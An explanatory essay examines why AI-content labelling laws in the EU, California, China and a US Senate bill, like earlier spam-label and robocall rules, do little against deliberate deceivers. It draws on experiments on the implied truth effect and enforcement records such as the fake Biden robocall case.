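# Why mandatory disclosure rules fail against noncompliant actors, and what works

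## What AI labelling laws require and who does not comply

AI labelling laws require the makers of AI tools, or the people who publish the tools' output, to disclose that a machine generated or altered the content. They are one kind of disclosure rule, which is a legal duty to state a fact about one's own message, product or content. Older disclosure rules require advertisers to identify their advertisements as advertising, and marketers to give a valid postal address in commercial emails. Since 2024, the European Union, California and China have adopted AI labelling rules, and the United States has a federal bill.

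According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the EU aims to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation and fraud. Labelling is poorly suited to that aim because the people legislators most want to reach have the least reason to comply. A fraudster, for example, gains nothing from a fake video labelled as AI-generated. Regulators had the same problem with spam, automated phone calls and counterfeit goods, where they also tried verifying what is genuine, making bulk abuse more expensive, cutting abusers off from services they need, and putting responsibility on intermediaries (the firms that carry, host, sell or process payment for what others send).

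### An unlabelled video of a mayor

Suppose a resident of a small European town, angry about a planning decision, uses an AI tool to make a video in which the mayor admits to taking a developer's money. The resident posts it on a social network without labelling it as artificial, and many neighbours believe it. The video is a deepfake, which means realistic image, audio or video content that is generated or altered by AI and would falsely appear authentic.

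Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires the tool's maker to build a hidden signal into the file. The resident could also have added a caption, and the social network could have looked for the signal and shown its users a notice. But if the tool's maker included the signal, nobody in this story has broken Article 50.

The Act does not require the resident to label the video because it exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The scope of that exemption was unclear until the summer of 2026. The legal publisher Conventus Law reported that a draft of the guidelines included a nearly identical case, a deepfake of a local mayor shared on social media to criticise policy decisions, and did not exempt it. But in the final text of 20 July, the European Commission lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media among the uses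 outside the Act. The Act does not require the social network to label the video either, because the network had no authority over the use of the tool. The Commission encourages such firms to preserve marks and labels, and very large platforms have separate duties under another law, the Digital Services Act. The mayor may still have a defamation claim, but that claim concerns the lie and would be just as strong if the video had carried a label in small print.

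A political consultancy that made the same clip for a rival candidate would have to label it and could be fined for not doing so. The same would apply to the resident if the clip were part of a channel that regularly earned money, because the Commission counts any such activity as professional.

### How software marks a file

Here, a label is a notice that people can see or hear. A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file that software can detect, and it comes in two main forms.

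Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the date and camera model that a phone stores with each photograph. It is easy to add, but a screenshot loses it by copying only the picture. A watermark is a detectable pattern in the content itself, such as changes to the brightness of many pixels that are too small for viewers to notice. Because the pattern is part of the picture, a copy can keep it. Google's watermark is SynthID, which Massin described in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026).

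A provenance record is metadata that sets out where a file came from and how people or software changed it. The maker often signs the record cryptographically. Software computes a short code from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the record has been altered since. C2PA is the industry standard for these signed records, which users see under the name Content Credentials.

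Labelling depends on who controls the software. A company that offers an AI model as an online service runs it on its own computers and can mark every file before the user receives it. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the trained parameters. A person who runs such a model at home also controls the code around it and can delete the step that adds the mark.

### Article 50 and its code of practice

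The AI Act divides labelling duties between two roles. One is the provider, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in machine-readable form and make available a means of detecting the mark. Their technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission understands robustness to cover deliberate attacks as well as ordinary alterations. Systems that merely assist with standard editing are exempt.

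A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal use. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes to the people who encounter them, no later than first exposure. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty, because viewers cannot perceive it without a tool. The duty applies regardless of intent if the foreseeable audience would take the content for authentic. It is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody bears editorial responsibility.

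Complete open-source systems must comply with Article 50, but open-source components are exempt, and the Commission counts models as components. A group that publishes only a model's weights therefore has no duty to mark the model's output. That duty falls on whoever builds a working system with the weights, who may be the person who wants an unmarked video.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission's official answers to common questions, describes one grace period, which gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to meet the marking duty. Deployers had no extension. The grace period is now over, as the AI governance writer Luiza Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Images, audio and video from before August still need no label, so older deepfakes can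 lawfully circulate without one.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing.

The European Commission published a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026 to help firms comply, and later assessed it as adequate. The code has one section for providers and another for deployers, with an optional EU icon for visible labels. Providers that sign agree to mark content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026) explains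 that layers are needed because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. In return for signing, supervisors look mainly at whether a firm has kept to the code, while firms outside it can expect more requests for information. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, but these are mostly organisations that were willing to comply. The developer of a tool for impersonation scams has no use for a good relationship with a supervisor, and so has little reason to sign.

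### California, China and the bill in the US Senate

California's SB 942, as amended by AB 853, places its main duties on toolmakers. From 2 August 2026, it covers developers whose generative systems are accessible in the state and have at least one million monthly users, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026). They must embed a hidden disclosure containing the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool and the option of a visible label, which a user who wants to deceive can decline.

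From 1 January 2027, sites that host generative AI systems, including those that offer model weights for download, must not make noncompliant systems available in California. This partly closes the gap that the EU leaves around open-weight models. Makers of cameras and recorders must embed disclosures by default from 2028. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. Bloomberg Law wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration might bring a legal challenge. Utah and Washington have passed similar laws.

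China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies, have applied since 1 September 2025. Services that generate content must put a visible label on material that could confuse the public and an implicit label in the file's metadata. People who upload AI-generated content must declare it. Unlike in the EU, private individuals have no general exemption, so the mayor's critic would have broken a rule in China. Platforms must check files for the metadata. However, a service may provide a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the service keeps a log for at least six months.

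The United States has no federal labelling standard. Senator Brian Schatz's bill, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, would require providers to embed both a visible label and a machine-readable disclosure in the content, leaving users no choice about labelling. It would also ban knowingly adding false provenance information in order to deceive, knowingly distributing unlabelled AI content for financial benefit, and selling tools designed to strip labels. A prankster who posts an unlabelled fake without adding false provenance information or benefiting financially appears to break neither of the first two bans. Bloomberg Law reported that, as of June 2026, neither chamber of Congress had considered any legislation on AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse.

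### Four kinds of noncompliant actor

A missing label looks the same whatever the reason, but whether a legal duty can help depends on that reason. Noncompliant actors, the people and firms that break a rule, fall roughly into four kinds.

Some violators do not know that the rules apply to them. A baker who uses AI to make the cakes in an advertisement look better than the real ones has probably never thought of the result as a deepfake. Under the guidelines, it can be one if it misleads customers about the product, but a photograph of the real cake against an AI-generated background usually is not. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) discusses other borderline cases, including beauty filters, background extension and face-swapping. Clear guidance helps people like the baker comply, as does software that adds the label by default. Heavy fines would mostly punish people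 who were confused about the rules, and under the Senate bill a court could reduce or cancel damages for violators who had no reason to know they were breaking the law.

Others are careless. For example, an advertising agency may know the rule but lose the label when a freelancer re-edits the clip. A labelling duty works largely as intended in such cases, because compliance costs little and the agency has a reputation and money to lose. The EU code's measures for deployers, which include staff training and a way to correct missing labels, suit such actors well.

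A calculating actor knows the rule and weighs the profit from breaking it against the expected penalty. Let *g* be the extra profit from leaving the label off, *p* the chance of a penalty and *F* its size. Leaving the label off is profitable whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *F*. If an unlabelled celebrity endorsement brings in an extra €20,000 and the likely fine is €200,000, a seller who cares only about money will comply when the chance of a fine exceeds one in ten. A high statutory maximum has little effect when *p* is close to zero, so a duty to label can change this group's behaviour only if it is enforced.

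Malicious actors are different because they aim to deceive. A gang that sells fake investments with a cloned celebrity's voice would lose its entire gain if it labelled the audio. It already faces prison for fraud, so a further fine for the missing label hardly affects its decision. Article 50 formally applies to the gang. It earns money regularly, so it cannot claim personal use, and a deployer abroad must also label its content if it foresees an audience in the EU. Sekwenz describes it as common for platforms to rely on uploaders to declare AI content, but this means relying on the gang to disclose its own fakes.

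A disclosure rule can still give authorities a simpler case against people whose fraud would be hard to establish, because showing that a video lacked a label is much easier than proving that its maker meant to deceive. But a simpler case does not help authorities find the maker, which they still have to do.

The provider's duty also differs from the deployer's in that it does not depend on the user's honesty, because the tool inserts the mark. The mark will stay on content from a malicious user who does not know about it or does not bother to remove it. A more careful malicious user can strip the mark or switch to a tool that never adds one. Even when the mark remains, it protects nobody unless an intermediary reads it and acts.

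### Three yardsticks

The most important measure of these laws and their alternatives is whether they reduce harm: fewer victims, less money lost, and fewer viewers who believe false videos. The number of labels is a poor measure because it can rise while the number of victims stays the same.

Honest users spend time and money on compliance, and labelling mistakes also harm them. In a study of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok that Sekwenz cites, 37.3% of the videos that researchers examined by hand carried a warning even though their information was benign. A similar error with AI labels could lead a platform to demote or remove a genuine photograph.

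A rule's effect also depends on whether abusers switch to other tools. California's duties for developers do not cover tools below one million monthly users, and people can run a downloaded model without a provider monitoring them. If a rule reduces the number of fakes made with large services but the same people make as many with other software, the public is no better off. Measures work better when switching is slow or expensive, or when abusers have few alternatives.

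## What a label tells the reader when only honest senders use it

In the early 2000s, legislators in the United States, Europe and Asia tried to control spam by requiring senders to label unsolicited email advertisements, often by starting the subject line with "ADV:". Recipients could then skip the advertisements, and email programs could sort them automatically. AI labels likewise require the sender to state a fact that may make the message less persuasive, and a sender who leaves it out gains an advantage over everyone who complies.

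### The ADV subject line

Colorado passed the first of the American laws in 2000, and most of the others followed in 2003. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s 2005 report to Congress, *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam*, counts 20 states with such laws. Some covered only pornographic mail. Most had little time to work before the federal CAN-SPAM Act overrode them on 1 January 2004.

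The FTC's *False Claims in Spam* (2003) examined about 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails while a few of the laws were in force. Members of the public had forwarded roughly 450 of them, another 450 had arrived at addresses that investigators planted on websites and in chat rooms, and 100 came from staff inboxes. Only 2% had "ADV" in the subject line.

The 2% figure is not a compliance rate, because only five states had a labelling law in force at the time, by the FTC's count, and many of the senders may have had no duty to use the label. But a wider duty might not have changed much. A third of the messages had a false sender line, and two-thirds showed some sign of falsity in the sender line, the subject line or the text. People who disguise their identity are unlikely to worry about a missing label. Filtering does not explain the low figure, since many internet providers told the FTC that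 they had chosen not to filter on the label.

National rules in other countries did little better. A British parliamentary group reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the country, even by organisations that otherwise considered themselves law-abiding, broke the rule that recipients must be able to recognise it as advertising on arrival. South Korea required the Korean equivalent of "ADV" from 2001, and many spammers evaded filters for the exact word by adding irregular characters, as in "A\*D\*V\*". The legislature banned such alterations in 2002. Later that year it added an "@" sign to the required label because the amount of spam had not fallen. Japan introduced a label in 2002 and saw no decrease either. Spam was growing worldwide in these years, so its volume cannot show how much the laws prevented, but neither country could show that its law had reduced spam.

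### The FTC's argument to Congress

The CAN-SPAM Act required the FTC to either draw up a plan for a federal label or explain its objections to one. In June 2005, the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 4–1 to submit a report advising against the label. Staff had interviewed 30 people from 19 organisations and ordered nine internet providers, which together held over 60% of the consumer email market, to supply data on spam.

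A legitimate retailer would obey the rule and label its mail, and filters would then move that mail to the junk folder. Some recipients would miss offers they wanted, and the retailer would lose sales.

Outlaw spammers, as the FTC called them, would not label their mail. They were already breaking the CAN-SPAM Act and possibly other laws, so the prospect of one more violation would not deter them. A filter that looked only for labels would therefore remove honest advertising from the inbox and let fraudulent mail through. Recipients who no longer saw any labelled mail would also be unsure whether a missing label meant a message was safe.

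The label would not help investigators either. They could already recognise illegal spam easily, because a typical message broke several rules at once. They struggled to find the sender, since email had no standard way to check who had sent a message. FTC staff contacted the attorney general's office in each of the 20 states and found only one successful case, in which California charged a sender under virtually every provision of its spam law, including the labelling rule, and won a $2 million penalty. Missouri filed two cases but could not serve the papers on the defendants.

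The FTC also thought that providers already had better tools, since they blocked computers known to send spam and scored each message by how often its words appeared in mail that customers had reported. Microsoft announced in 2004 that its filter stopped 95% of the spam coming into Hotmail. Such filters work without the sender's cooperation, unlike a filter that reads labels. The FTC advised Congress to encourage email authentication instead, which checks that a message comes from the domain it names.

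### The SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT label

Congress did impose one label, a warning on pornographic email that the CAN-SPAM Act required the FTC to prescribe. Since May 2004, the subject line of such a message has had to begin with "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:". The sender must also keep sexual material out of the part that recipients see when they first open the message. Mail to people who have agreed to receive it is exempt.

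In the FTC's 2003 sample, which predates this rule, about a third of the adult messages had a false subject line, and 17% of the offers for pornography displayed nudity as soon as the recipient opened them. A sender who relied on a misleading subject line to get a message opened could not add the warning without giving up that method.

In July 2005, the FTC announced charges against seven companies for breaking the rule, and four of them agreed to pay about $1.16 million in total. The cases show that the FTC could enforce the rule against businesses it could identify and locate, but not how many senders complied. The agency's 2005 report on labelling gives no figure for compliance either.

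### The sender's calculation

A calculating sender weighs the extra profit from leaving the label off against the expected penalty, *p* × *F*. That profit has two parts: the cost of complying, *c*, and the revenue lost because of the label, *r*. If *F* counts only what the authorities can actually collect, the sender labels only if

*c* + *r* < *p* × *F*

Suppose a retailer and a spammer each expect to earn $10,000 from a mailing, and adding the label costs each $100. The retailer's customers know the shop, so the label loses it only a tenth of its revenue, or $1,000. If it leaves the label off, it has a 5% chance of a $50,000 fine that it would have to pay in full, so its expected penalty is $2,500. Labelling costs it only $1,100 in total, so the retailer complies.

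The spammer sells a worthless product to people who would delete an obvious advertisement unread, so the label would cost nearly the whole $10,000. Suppose the spammer has a 1% chance of a $2 million judgment like the one in California. If the authorities could collect all of it, the expected penalty would be $20,000, and the spammer should comply. If they can collect only $20,000, the expected penalty is $200. Raising the fine to $20 million would not increase the expected penalty, because the spammer would still pay no more than $20,000.

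By the same formula, if providers used the label to filter out advertising, the honest retailer would also lose its whole $10,000, and complying would no longer pay. Fewer senders therefore want to use a label that recipients act on. An AT&T representative warned the FTC that filtering on the label would drive email marketing underground or out of legitimate channels. AI labels may create a similar pressure, since *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which labelled posts received less engagement.

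### What a missing label means

If honest senders label their AI posts and deceptive senders do not, readers have to decide what to make of the posts without labels. Suppose a social media feed of 1,000 posts contains 270 honest AI posts, 30 deceptive AI posts, and 700 honest posts made without AI. Suppose also that honest users label 90% of their AI posts and deceptive users label 10% of theirs.

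| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI content | 243 | 27 | 270 |
| Deceptive AI content | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Posts made without AI | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 246 | 754 | 1,000 |

Only 3 of the 246 labelled posts (1.2%) are deceptive, compared with 27 of the 754 unlabelled posts (3.6%) and 3.0% of the whole feed. Readers are therefore mistaken if they treat the label as a warning or its absence as reassurance.

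A missing label is still evidence of how a post was made. AI content makes up 30% of the feed but only 7% of the unlabelled posts, so a reader can correctly conclude that an unlabelled post is probably not AI content. The only mistake would be to trust the post more for that reason.

This result depends on how often deceptive posts carry a label. In this feed, a missing label becomes reassuring once more than about 25% of deceptive posts are labelled, because they are then more likely to carry a label than the average post. If half of them did, only 15 of 742 unlabelled posts would be deceptive, or 2.0%. People who want to deceive will not label their own posts that often, so somebody else would have to do it. Platforms do this to some extent. In an audit of four large platforms, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified.

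### Experiments on the implied truth effect

Psychologists first studied how people interpret a missing label by looking at fact-checkers' warnings. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues proposed that when some false headlines carry a warning, people assume that fact-checkers have confirmed the others. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that a rational reader would also trust the other headlines more. In a simplified version of their model, half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers flag half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of 100 headlines, 25 then carry a warning, and 50 of the other 75 are true. A headline without a warning therefore has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50% before any were flagged.

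In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw a notice on six of the 12 false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised the perceived accuracy of the rest by 0.011. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

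The second experiment used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. The researchers asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. Participants who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

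Fact-checkers look for falsehoods, so a headline they have not flagged is somewhat more likely to be true. But when senders apply AI labels to their own posts, deceptive posts are the most likely to go unlabeled, and readers who take a missing label as a sign that a post is more likely to be true are misled.

Recent experiments suggest that some readers make this inference anyway. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States news posts that combined a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels with some errors. Labels helped participants reject false claims with AI images. They judged 84.9% of these claims correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants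 in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

The coefficients in the researchers' model imply that correct answers about false claims with human-made images fell by roughly three percentage points, a loss about as large as the gain. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. AI labelling laws do not cover false claims with human-made images, such as an old photograph presented as new.

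*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events shown in 12 posts had really happened. Six of the images were AI-generated or altered with AI. A control group saw no labels, while the other participants saw three of the six labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. The increase was clear only for genuine photographs. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, too small to distinguish from chance.

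Other results are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports a near-zero overall effect on unlabelled AI images of political subjects, which it attributes to two opposing reactions. Labels made participants more likely to think that later, unlabelled images were human-made, but also more suspicious in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study of text headlines that also found no spillover.

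Labelling therefore increases belief in unlabelled fakes only slightly, if at all. Even a small increase could matter, because unlabelled fakes are likely to outnumber labelled ones. In the feed of 1,000 posts, about a quarter carry a label, the same share that participants saw in the German experiment. If its results applied to that feed, belief would fall by 0.09 for each of the three labelled deceptive posts, a total of 0.27, and rise by 0.019 for each of the 27 unlabelled ones, a total of 0.51. Overall, readers would believe the deceptive posts slightly more than if nobody had labelled anything. With the smaller estimate of 0.011 for AI images alone, the rise would total 0.30 and the two effects would almost cancel out.

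On the larger estimate, labels reduce overall belief in deceptive posts only if more than one in six of those posts are labeled. The calculation is rough, partly because people probably look at posts more carefully in a survey than when scrolling through a feed.

### When silence reveals bad news

Economic theory suggests that silence should count against deceivers. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that buyers can learn a product's quality without a disclosure law by treating a seller's silence as bad news.

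Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and each can prove the car's value at no cost. Buyers at first offer the average, $3,000, for any car without proof. The owners of the two best cars can get more than that, so they prove what their cars are worth. Buyers then realise that the other three are worth $2,000 on average and lower their offer to that, so the owner of the $3,000 car provides proof too. The offer falls to $1,500, and the owner of the $2,000 car does the same. Only the worst car remains without proof, so buyers can infer that it is worth $1,000.

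This works only if buyers can check what sellers disclose. If any owner could claim without proof that a car was worth $5,000, buyers would ignore the claim. Buyers must also know that the seller has information to disclose, and must infer that it is unfavourable when the seller withholds it.

AI content often meets neither condition. A forger can write "real" under a fake photograph as easily as anyone else. Many people with real photographs have no easy way to prove it, so their silence looks the same as the forger's. People scrolling through a feed may also never wonder whether an unlabeled picture should have had a label, unlike buyers who have noticed that a seller is withholding proof.

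For a third group in their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues stamped "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The implied truth effect disappeared, and participants were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all. The instructions named the fact-checking site behind the stamps, and the headlines' writers could not add stamps themselves. A mark for genuine photographs would likewise need to be one that forgers could not add.

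### What disclosure rules achieve

Jon Leibowitz, the commissioner who voted against the FTC's 2005 report, thought his colleagues had judged the ADV label by the wrong standard. He agreed that it would do little against fraud, but argued that Congress had asked about it mainly as a convenience for people who did not want advertising from legitimate companies either. He quoted a senator who cited a survey in which 82% of respondents considered unsolicited bulk email unwelcome even when it came from such companies.

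Leibowitz also pointed out that legitimate marketers, not spammers, had opposed mandatory labelling in Congress. They feared that people would not read labelled mail, which would worry only firms that expected to comply. A disclosure rule can therefore change what law-abiding firms do, even if it has no effect on anyone else. Many readers want labels too. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76% of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, although the labels had not made them better judges overall.

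His strongest point was that as filters removed more of the fraudulent mail, legitimate marketers sent a growing share of what reached the inbox, so a label would have covered a larger share of it. The same would be true of AI labels if platforms could remove most deceptive posts by other means. A missing label would then mislead few people, and readers could still learn from the labels how honest content was made.

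The legal scholar Eric Goldman disliked the argument that a rule is futile because lawbreakers will ignore it. He wrote in *FTC Votes Against Mandatory Spam Labeling* that if a disclosure is worth having, the law should require it and the authorities should enforce it. He opposed the ADV label instead because he expected people to discard everything marked as advertising, including offers they would have liked. The experiments with AI labels support his concern, since participants doubted true claims when the image beside them was labeled.

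Labelling duties also reach careless users, especially if software adds the label by default. In the feed of 1,000 posts, this could get the 27 unlabelled honest AI posts labelled. Readers would gain little protection, because the 27 unlabelled deceptive posts would remain. But every unlabelled AI post would now be deceptive, up from half, so a platform that could detect AI content would have a good reason to investigate any it found without a label.

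Arizona's legislators supported the ADV label partly because a missing label is easy to prove. The FTC replied that an extra charge for omitting it would help only against senders who were generally law-abiding and easy to find. In the California case, the labelling violation was one of many charges against a sender the state had already identified.

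## Why fines seldom reach the sender

A fine deters people only if they expect to pay it, and collecting one takes six steps. Somebody must detect the violation, identify the sender and establish that a court or regulator has jurisdiction. The authorities must then prove the case, order a penalty and collect the money.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose the authorities detect 90% of illegal robocall campaigns (automated calls that play a recorded message) and identify the sender in half of those. Suppose they have jurisdiction over 60% of the senders they identify, can prove 80% of those cases, issue an order in 90% of the cases they can prove, and collect from 20% of the people they fine. Although most of these rates are fairly high, the sender pays in only about 4% of campaigns.

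### Where cases stop

Regulators usually learn about violations, even when no fine reaches the sender. Americans sent the FTC 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal year 2025, mostly about robocalls, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

Identifying the sender is harder. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) describes spammers who gave false details when they registered domain names and hid behind several layers of businesses. Phone calls are easier to trace, but the trace can end at a carrier that does not know who its customer is. In February 2024, staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, received calls from people posing as an FCC "Fraud Prevention team", which does not exist. One caller demanded $1,000 in gift cards. A year later, the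 FCC proposed fining the carrier, Telnyx, for failing to identify the customer behind the calls (Ledbetter, 2025, *FCC Proposes Almost $4.5 Million Fine for Illegal Robocall Scheme*).

Other cases fail because the sender operates across borders. One robocall group that the FCC named as a threat in 2024 had people and companies in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and India. Even a successful investigation can take a long time to produce an order. Commsrisk's *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress* counts only four groups of robocallers that the FCC tried to fine in 2022 and 2023. In one of these cases, 435 days passed between the proposed $116 million fine and the final order.

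### What the FCC and the FTC have collected

The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) shows that the agency issued one forfeiture order (a final fine) in 2024 under the statute on robocalls and false caller ID. Neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any money that year for violations of the statute. According to Commsrisk, the Department of Justice had also collected nothing on the FCC's robocall cases from January 2022 to November 2023.

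The FCC cannot collect an unpaid fine itself, so it refers the case to the Department of Justice. The FCC's report lists ten such referrals since August 2018. Five of the fines total about $547 million, including $300 million against a group called Sumco Panama and $120 million against Adrian Abramovich, who, according to Kelley Drye's *CommLaw Monitor*, placed over 96 million calls with false caller ID.

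Collection was no better in the 2010s. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the FCC had ordered $208 million in robocall fines since 2015, of which the government had collected $6,790.

The FTC, which also pursues unwanted calls, has recovered far more. The Journal reported in 2019 that the FTC had collected about $121 million, or 8%, of the $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, in In Compliance Magazine, mistakenly attributes the $1.5 billion to the FCC, but it gives the agencies' explanation for the shortfall, which is that small operators close or change identity and others keep their assets abroad. By early 2026, the FTC reported having collected nearly $400 million since the Do Not Call registry began.

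### How the Supreme Court described an FCC fine

In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because defendants have a right to a jury trial. AT&T and Verizon, which the FCC had fined over their handling of customers' location data, then argued that the FCC's fines were unconstitutional too.

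The carriers lost 8–1 on 4 June 2026. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the FCC keeps its power to fine because its fines are not binding. A company can pay and appeal, or it can do nothing, in which case the Department of Justice has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury. In that trial, according to the ruling, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026). Until the government wins, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the company in other proceedings.

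The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay. Large carriers still have reasons to settle, since a trial is expensive and they have a reputation to protect, but a robocaller who expects no lawsuit has little reason to pay. The law firm FBT Gibbons noted that, since the ruling, the Department of Justice had not issued a formal policy on enforcing these fines.

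### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, a company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. The calls used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to urge people to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November.

The political consultant Steve Kramer had organised the calls. He had earlier worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, whose campaign denied any involvement. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a street magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs software. Kramer wanted a local number on the caller ID because people would be more likely to answer. He chose the number of a Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden and who then spent the evening and the next day dealing with the consequences.

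Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the caller ID was false. But investigators traced them to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which named its customer, Life Corporation. In response to a subpoena, Life Corporation identified its sister company Voice Broadcasting as the firm that had placed the calls, and Kramer as the client, 17 days after the calls. Kramer publicly admitted responsibility later that month.

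The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and confirmed it in September. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The fine was for false caller ID, not for breaking the restrictions on robocalls (Inside Global Tech, 2024). Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the proposal but never responded to the allegations. The FCC referred the unpaid fine to the Department of Justice on 3 December 2024.

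New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the message did not name Biden, who was not a declared candidate in the primary, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer also called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

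Three voters and the League of Women Voters sued Kramer, who did not appear in court and had apparently tried to avoid being served. A magistrate judge explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that the acquittal did not block the civil claims, which require less proof. In November 2025, the court ordered Kramer to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country.

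Kramer said he would not pay the voters. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he had also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine. Under a five-year limit, the Department of Justice has until late September 2029 to sue for the money.

### The carrier that signed the calls

Lingo had signed 3,978 of the calls at attestation level A, the highest grade a carrier can use to vouch for a caller's right to a number. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo had relied on a certification from Life Corporation, its customer for 16 years, instead of checking the number itself.

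The FCC contacted Lingo 16 days after the calls and warned that other carriers could block its traffic if it did not stop illegal calls. In May the agency proposed a $2 million fine, and less than three months later Lingo settled for $1 million.

| | Steve Kramer, sender | Lingo Telecom, carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged violation | False caller ID | Signing calls at level A without the required checks |
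| Proposed fine | $6 million | $2 million |
| Response | No answer to the allegations | Cooperation and a settlement |
| Financial outcome | $6 million order, which he refused to pay | Agreement to pay $1 million |
| Change in future conduct | Court ban after a private lawsuit | Compliance plan for all its call signing |

The settlement also required Lingo to appoint a compliance officer and, according to the law firm Michalsons, to report on its compliance for three years. Lingo had an office, revenue and a business that depended on other carriers accepting its calls, so it could not ignore the FCC as Kramer did. The settlement could also affect every customer who places calls through Lingo, whereas a fine on Kramer would mainly affect him.

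Some carriers don't cooperate with the FCC. In April 2024, it told one, Veriwave, to investigate apparently illegal "tax relief" calls on its network, and Veriwave did not respond. A carrier that depends on illegal traffic may be as willing as the sender to ignore a regulator.

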